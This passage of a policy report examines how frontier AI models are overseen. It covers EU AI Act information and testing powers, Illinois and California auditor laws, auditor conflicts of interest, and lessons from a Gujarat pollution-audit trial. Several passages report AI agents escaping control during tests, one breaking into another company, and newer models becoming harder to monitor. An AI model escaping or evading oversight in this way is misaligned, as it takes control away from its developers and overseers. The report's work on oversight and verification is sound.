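*Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents a company has drawn up under the Act, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, covers testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is to check whether a company complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can therefore investigate a suspected systemic risk without first reviewing information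 gathered under Article 91, and it doesn't strictly need an alert.

The panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 90* of the Act. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority of members to approve one. An alert doesn't force the Commission to test the model.

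In July 2026 the European Commission settled many of the practical details of its access to models in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access can include a model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during use. It can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a company could not satisfy an order with the kind of slow, shared connection that testers described to Axios. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record the test, which AISI had to ask companies to promise in 2024.

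### A doubtful cyber result

Suppose a company releases a model and reports a low risk of cyber misuse, because the model failed nearly all of the company's hard hacking tasks. The AI Office's staff notice that scores were still rising when the runs hit their token limit. Then an engineer at the company tells the office that the team was short of time and used a basic harness. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the office's anonymous channel for such reports.

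The office could begin with a "structured dialogue", an optional conversation about the company's tests and safeguards. It could then send a request under Article 91 for the harness, the token limits, the number of attempts, the logs of failed runs, and scores at several budgets. It could also ask whether the testers used a version without refusal training and what any outside evaluators had said. METR asks similar questions when it reviews companies' tests, but companies don't risk a fine for misleading it.

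Full answers from the company might not settle the matter, because documents can't show what the model could have done with a better harness. The Commission could call the information insufficient and order access under Article 92. The company might object that complete answers are sufficient by definition. The Commission could avoid that argument by relying on the article's other ground, investigating a systemic risk.

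The Commission's order would have to specify the type of access, the reason and the deadline. The Commission could appoint outside experts to run the test, choosing them directly from the scientific panel, from a list built through an open call, or through a public procurement contract. The company could object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission would decide.

The experts would do best to start with a near-repeat test that keeps the company's tasks, scoring and model version and changes only the harness and the token limit. If the scores barely moved, the company's report would look much more credible. If the model now solved most of the tasks, the experts could be fairly sure that weak elicitation explained the low scores. They could then run a complementary test, such as an attack on a simulated network, to see how much the difference matters.

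Failing to test properly or to reduce the risk could put the company in breach of the Act, but a high score alone would not. If the company offers stronger safeguards, the Commission can make those commitments binding. It can also restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes.

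In an urgent case, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, including by keeping the model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made an initial finding that the company has broken the Act.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

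This whole procedure would probably take place after release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission has stronger powers than AISI, but it therefore has no clear right to the early access that AISI gets by asking.

### The first requests

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office titled them "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges companies to answer.

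Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In the other, it asked developers it has not named about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital, a certification firm, reports that the office wanted to know what access outside evaluators get and how companies follow up on their safety recommendations. The question about follow-up is a good one, since OpenAI adopted only about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

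The summer's accidents led to further questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office sent requests to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In November, Virkkunen said that more specific questions had just gone out. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

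Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

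The lawyers have a good argument when the model is unreleased, since breaking into another company does not seem to count as putting a product on the market. Their case is weaker for a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it. The Commission may also try to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which people who spoke to Bloomberg said was possible.

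Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, more than three months had passed since the first requests, and there was no public report of a test under Article 92. At that pace, the Commission could easily end up testing a model that its maker has already replaced.

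### Who would run the test

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The Commission announced another 38 people for the office just before enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an AP report on KIRO 7's site. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that still put the safety unit at about 40 people. The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't have to enforce a law.

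The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also invited contractors to bid to provide technical help with AI safety, including testing agents. It would probably depend on such contractors or on the scientific panel for a demanding test.

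National quotas shaped the panel's membership. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, writes that member states insisted on at least one expert from each country and 80% of members from the EU and four associated states. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable specialist and wanted members who had tested models independently.

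The panel does include some, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. But when the Commission appoints an expert to run a test, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo signed its agreement with OpenAI in November, so the Commission would have to weigh that agreement before asking Hobbhahn to test an OpenAI model, even though panel members serve in a personal capacity.

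This problem will affect many of the best candidates, because evaluators learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that make them, usually under contract. The Commission may have to choose less experienced people if it applies the independence rule strictly, but if it applies the rule loosely, a company that dislikes the result will have an easy objection.

The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention an alert.

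### Burden and capacity

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the first requests more complicated than their title suggested, but he described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

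Answering questions about its tests costs little for a company that spends billions on a model. Opening the model itself is riskier, because every outsider with access to the weights adds another way they could leak. The power to switch off logging keeps the Commission's questions confidential, but if an agent escaped during the test, as Mythos 5 did at AISI, the company would have no record of its own to help trace what happened.

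Other critics think the Commission is doing too little. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that moves as fast as AI. Pour Demain, a policy group, called the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The group recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

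In November, Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluating models and removing them from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as test results and computing use.

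Virkkunen's own account supports them. She said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. In those cases, a request for information can't reveal what the agents did.

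## Illinois and California: private auditors under state rules

The groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want a public authority that can verify what companies declare about themselves, whereas Illinois has given part of that job to private auditors. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York already had safety laws for these companies, but Illinois is the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

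California passed two laws about auditors in September. The state will register auditors, but AI developers won't have to hire one. Illinois will require companies to buy an audit without licensing the people who do it.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the computing total. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue needs no audit, though it must publish some basic facts about the model.

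A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Capitol News Illinois incorrectly gave the second figure as $1 million.

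From January 1, 2028, the auditor must report each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties. The Act doesn't require anyone to inspect or test a model, though the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes it as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems". The Act entitles the auditor to the "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but doesn't mention access to the model.

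Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model on virology questions and adding stronger filters above a certain score. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the score and added the filters if the score required them. The auditor would have no duty to ask whether the questions measure the danger or whether the threshold is too high. A company could pass an audit more easily under a weak framework than under an ambitious one, which gives it a reason to promise less.

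Even so, the audit covers something that OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators leave out, which is whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

A determined auditor might go further and conduct what amounts to a quality review, though the Act doesn't clearly require one. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor could therefore question a reassuring claim in a system card if the company's logs didn't support it, without rerunning any tests.

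### Who pays and who gets to read the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has no say in the choice. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that does other business with the developer, as Accenture did with Anthropic, could serve as its auditor.

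A developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the method. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets or security, for example, and must explain them as far as it safely can.

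The Illinois Act lets a company keep the permitted redactions even when the attorney general asks for the report, so an auditor's most serious finding could stay between the auditor and the company that hired it. METR negotiated the right to say publicly if it thinks Anthropic's redactions are excessive, but the Act gives auditors no such right.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer the law. It will collect reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, by default every three months. From 2029 it will send legislators a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents. It may also publish a list of compliant developers, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If the federal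 government adopts rules that are at least as strict and include an audit, the state can accept compliance with those instead. Illinois won't test models, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to check the auditors' work.

Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the audit covers, those with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. Companies probably worry more about an embarrassing public report than about the fine.

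The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. The amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. They also make large developers pay fees to cover the state's costs. The bill doesn't let private citizens sue.

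### What California did and did not pass

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who only measures a model's hacking ability would probably not need to register.

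The auditor must give the audited company a report that covers the results and the limits of the audit, including any gaps in evidence or access. Requiring auditors to disclose these gaps is good because readers tend to assume that the auditor saw everything. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, but the auditor must keep the supporting records for at least ten years.

California defines independence more broadly than Illinois. It bars any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment, but allows a reasonable fee for the audit. An auditor can't assess its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked at the audited company and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit.

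The rule is looser for auditors who go to work for a company they audited. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could start job talks as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards, which weren't written with AI models in mind.

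SB 813 covers a more select group of auditors, called "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how to recognize auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and when to suspend them. Companies may pay these organizations at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each organization must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

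Descriptions of SB 813 often fit an older draft. One early version gave developers a legal presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified their model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A person harmed by the model would have had to overcome that presumption in court. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June, when it instead set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The signed law contains neither the presumption nor the commission, though GovBuddy's summary still mentions the commission. Under the law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a court case.

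These organizations earn the title by showing that they can assess risk, and the law expressly does not require them to audit legal compliance. CIO Dive incorrectly reported that the law establishes how they can assess models for compliance with state law.

Keeping track of auditors could cost as much as the whole federal testing center. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

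Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California had taken a first step toward requiring audits. But the timing is awkward because the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. The 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

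### Why not leave it to a government institute?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for private audits. It starts from the problem that much of what outsiders need to know about a frontier model is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. Publishing more can't fully solve this, so someone independent has to see the private evidence and tell everyone else what to conclude from it.

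A government institute could do that, and Britain's AISI does some of it. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and agility. The US center and the EU's AI Office both seek outside help with testing, which gives that view some support. AISI is strong evidence that a government body can have the skill, but few governments have matched its resources.

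It is less clear whether private auditors or government agencies would get better access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. A company may well be franker with a firm bound by such terms than with an agency that could fine it. But it can turn a private auditor away, which it can't lawfully do to the European Commission.

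Their plan also divides power among several bodies. Private auditors would examine the companies, a separate nonprofit would discipline the auditors, and the government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. This division looks more attractive after the halt on publication at the US center, because several private auditors would be harder to silence than one center. But like other private evaluators, these auditors could not stop a release.

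The audits in their plan would go well beyond those in Illinois. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected. They would look at security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, and would state a level of assurance for each conclusion. A conclusion would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for example if the company changed the model. A company's main models could all have changed by the time anyone reads an Illinois report.

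Anthropic's proposal falls between the two. According to the California Assembly committee, the company wants a law under which an outside evaluator reads its full risk report, gets access to its most capable models, and publishes any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Amodei has also called for mandatory outside testing and for power to block models that fail. But under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would still hire the evaluator.

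### Auditing the auditors

The nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Until then, the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. The board is a private nonprofit, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

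The board inspects accounting firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the people who did the work, but they don't re-audit the company's accounts. In this report's terms, the inspection is a quality review of the auditor. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

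The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The four largest firms had lower rates, 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

An auditor can approve correct accounts on thin evidence, so these rates don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But AI auditing doesn't yet have the detailed standards, licensed staff or two decades of outside inspection that financial auditing has, so it would be optimistic to expect better work from it in the first few years.

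Skeptics of private audits can use these figures to show that firms chosen and paid by their clients often sign without enough evidence, even when they know an inspector may come. Supporters can answer that the public knows about the bad audits only because the board inspected them. Both points count against the Illinois arrangement, in which companies pay their auditors and no inspector checks the work. California's agency can remove an auditor from the registry, but AB 1405 has it investigate after someone reports misconduct, and a lenient audit that pleases the company may never lead to a complaint.

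### Referees chosen by the players

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects to letting developers select and pay their certifiers. A certifier known for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one. Competition, which is meant to raise standards, could therefore lower them, because the customer is the company under examination and may prefer low standards.

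The essay says that SB 813, a bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits, failed. This is out of date, because the bill became law without the shield. That change weakens the conflict of interest in California, since a favorable audit helps a company less if a court can disregard it. The conflict could be stronger in Connecticut, which has created a pilot program with up to five verification organizations whose certificates will help companies in court. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also rely on private organizations that developers hire.

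The small number of clients makes matters worse. Few AI developers are big enough for the Illinois audit, so a specialist auditor that loses one of them could lose a large part of its income, whereas a large accounting firm can lose one public company with little effect. The ban on paying for a particular result doesn't help much, since the auditor would still worry about losing next year's contract.

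AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little to cover likely claims, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. It can raise the premium when a developer's safeguards are weak, or refuse to cover a model until the developer fixes them. The insurer would presumably hire the same kind of evaluators, but they would then be working for a customer that loses money if their tests miss a danger.

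This is an improvement for ordinary accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's records, but it works less well for the catastrophes that worry Illinois. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, an accident that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer the same as one that does $100 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish between them. It is also difficult to set a price when the worst events have never happened.

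Insurance also covers only what a court would make the developer pay. If a terrorist uses a model to help build a weapon and the court blames only the terrorist, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to test for that danger. Some insurers may not want this business, since they have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests and recommend that frontier companies selling to governments carry explicit cover for AI risks. Insurance could therefore usefully supplement an audit, but an insurer would have little reason to publish what it found.

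### Evaluators with a cause

Refusing company money avoids one conflict of interest but can create another. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by Anton Leicht, points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for evaluation rules. Opponents can then say that the campaigners want laws that would keep their allies employed. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

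The same objection could be raised against Brundage and colleagues. Their co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if governments followed the paper's advice. The paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. The people who know most about testing models will usually have some stake in more testing, so the argument has to be judged on its merits, but a hostile legislator may dismiss it because of that stake.

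Leicht describes the opposite bias from the one AI Frontiers warns about. Alarming findings bring an evaluator attention, and they can also suit a company that wants its model to look powerful. An evaluator may therefore feel pressure to demonstrate something frightening a model can do, even when a duller test of what it usually does would be more informative.

He would separate the technical work from the politics. Evaluators would be ordinary businesses, less driven by a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would decide which tests to order. Turning evaluators into businesses would make the first conflict worse if AI companies remained the customers, so his proposal only makes sense if someone else hires the evaluators and has the money to pay them.

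### Changing who hires the auditor

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and both states require some. An Illinois report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest, while California will publish details of each auditor's services, qualifications and methods. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of all financial relationships. Such disclosure would let readers discount a report from an auditor who depends heavily on one client, but it would not end that dependence.

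Neither state requires rotation, which would make a company change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor who will lose the client anyway has less future business to protect and knows that a successor may find its mistakes. American rules for public companies require only the lead audit partner to step aside after five years, and the firm can stay. Changing firms would be difficult in AI because few groups are qualified and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Changing only the lead auditor would be easier at first, and California's agency could probably require it under its power to add independence standards.

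Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor with the easiest conditions. They propose waiting periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The most direct would be a common fund that developers pay into, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. A public body would choose each company's auditor and pay it from the fund. Companies would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another contract. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested a version of this.

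Illinois already has part of what it would need for publicly appointed auditors, since it will charge large developers fees to administer the law. Legislators would have to raise those fees and give a public body the power to appoint auditors. Companies would probably object to letting in auditors they didn't choose, although the Act's limits on copying and removing documents could still apply.

The harder choice is who appoints the auditors. A governor's office could send friendly auditors to a favored company and hostile ones to its rival. An independent board could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified groups, excluding any that do other business with the company. The list would be short at first, so some companies would have only one or two possible auditors, and the board would have to pay enough to attract more.

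## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered factories that could cause serious pollution to get an outside audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill, as AI developers will in Illinois. In 2009 and 2010 four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of the eligible factories in two regions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

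Under the old system, auditors visited a factory three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent their report to both the factory and the regulator. Auditors still filed dishonest reports, even though the regulator could strike them off for inaccuracy and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the samples.

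### What the reform changed

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the reform group and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin. The money came from a central pool they had raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether factories would willingly pay into such a fund.

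Staff from engineering colleges then made back-checks, visiting unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that 20% of their readings would be repeated, but not which ones.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

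### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

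The reform reduced these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit. It also didn't increase the share of factories that filed a report. Roughly three in ten filed none in a given year under either system.

Factories in the reform group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water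 pollutants. But most of the improvement was in water, and the estimated effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator usually threatened to close a factory, or cut off its electricity, when pollution was more than ten times the limit. It rarely did so when a factory was only slightly over, so those factories had little reason to clean up, even with an honest auditor.

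Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks as a single package. Someone who wants AI developers to pay into a common fund can cite Gujarat as evidence for the whole package, but not for the fund alone.

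Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well separately. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. An auditor who faced back-checks but depended on the factory for next year's contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest of the reform, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reform group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, provided that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, though the evidence is weaker. After the colleges had checked an auditor's work, that auditor reported more accurately at factories under the old system.

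The trial largely rules out the possibility that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year served factories under both systems, and these same firms reported more pollution under the new one.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that factories had hired under the old system. On average, 15 of them reported less pollution than the back-checks found, but some were close to accurate. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. Clean factories may have hired honest auditors to reassure the regulator. The sample was small, and the difference in audit fees could be chance. A careful AI developer might likewise pay extra for a strict auditor, but the few honest firms in Gujarat did not stop most others from underreporting pollution.

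Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, according to J-PAL. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, says in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the new rules also include a set fee and rechecks by academics. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, Law and Other Things warns that gaps in the national rules about who has authority and what the public can see could undermine the auditors' credibility.

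Governments can evidently run such a system on a large scale, but neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports a new measurement of the honesty of Gujarat's auditors since 2015. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the results could fade if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### How many back-checks are enough

Back-checks can keep auditors honest without covering every report. Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report and loses L if caught. The regulator back-checks a share p of reports, and each check has a chance d of detecting a falsehood. The auditor's expected loss from lying is p × d × L, so an auditor who cares only about money stays honest when

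p × d × L > g.

If g is 10, L is 100 and d is 0.8, a back-check costs a dishonest auditor 80 on average. The regulator then needs to check more than 12.5% of reports, because 0.125 × 80 = 10. If it halved the penalty, it would have to check more than 25%. If the penalty were below 12.5, even checking every report would not be enough.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could lose their license, but hardly anyone checked their readings, so the expected loss from lying was close to zero. With 20% of readings checked and d still at 0.8, the penalty needs to be only a little more than six times the gain from lying. The trial did not measure what auditors gained by lying or what they expected to lose, so it doesn't show that 20% was the right share to check.

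The condition also helps explain why good pay and back-checks work better together. A well-paid auditor has more to lose by lying, but only if someone might discover the lie. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

### Finding the errors in a single report

A government that has just received an AI company's test report faces a different problem, since it is too late to deter anything in that report. Suppose the report covers 40 tests and three of the results are wrong. An evaluator who repeats eight tests at random will find at least one error about 50% of the time, if a repeat always reveals an error. The chance that all three errors are among the 32 tests left out is

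(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) ≈ 0.50.

Repeating 16 tests raises the chance of finding an error to about 80%, and repeating 25 raises it to 95%. If repeating a test that contained an error revealed it only 80% of the time, repeating eight tests would find an error about 41% of the time, and repeating 16 about 69%.

These figures give every error equal weight. If only one of the three errors would change the decision to release the model, eight random repeats would include it 20% of the time. But an evaluator might be able to identify the eight tests that matter most to the decision, such as those with scores close to a danger threshold. Repeating those eight would catch the important error if it was among them, and would cost about the same as eight random repeats when the tests are similar.

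Research on inspections supports choosing targets carefully. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, partly because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator targeted using its own judgment. The paper's simulations suggest that targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

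Random inspections can still do some good. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reports that they reduced serious injuries and illnesses in American workplaces by 9% over five years, and estimates that better targeting could have prevented 66% more injuries at inspected workplaces.

Targeting the most important tests has two drawbacks. The evaluator can't estimate how many of the other results are wrong, as it could with a random sample. And a company that can predict which tests the evaluator will choose could misreport the others with little risk of being caught. To reduce both problems, the evaluator could repeat the five most important tests and three chosen at random from the other 35, which would give each of those 35 about a 9% chance of being checked.

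### What would carry over to AI

In Gujarat the auditors measured the pollution themselves, whereas AI companies run most of their own tests, and an Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company followed its own rules. Random assignment and a fixed fee could make such an auditor less lenient, but they would do little to stop a company from misreporting its scores. Back-checks could help with both problems if an independent body reviewed some of the auditor's files and repeated some of the company's tests.

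Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. If the Illinois law ends up covering five developers, back-checking 20% of the audits would mean checking one a year, and a developer could release several models between checks. It would be better to repeat a few tests from every developer's report each year. Random assignment of auditors would also need adjusting. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as auditors of frontier AI developers certainly would.

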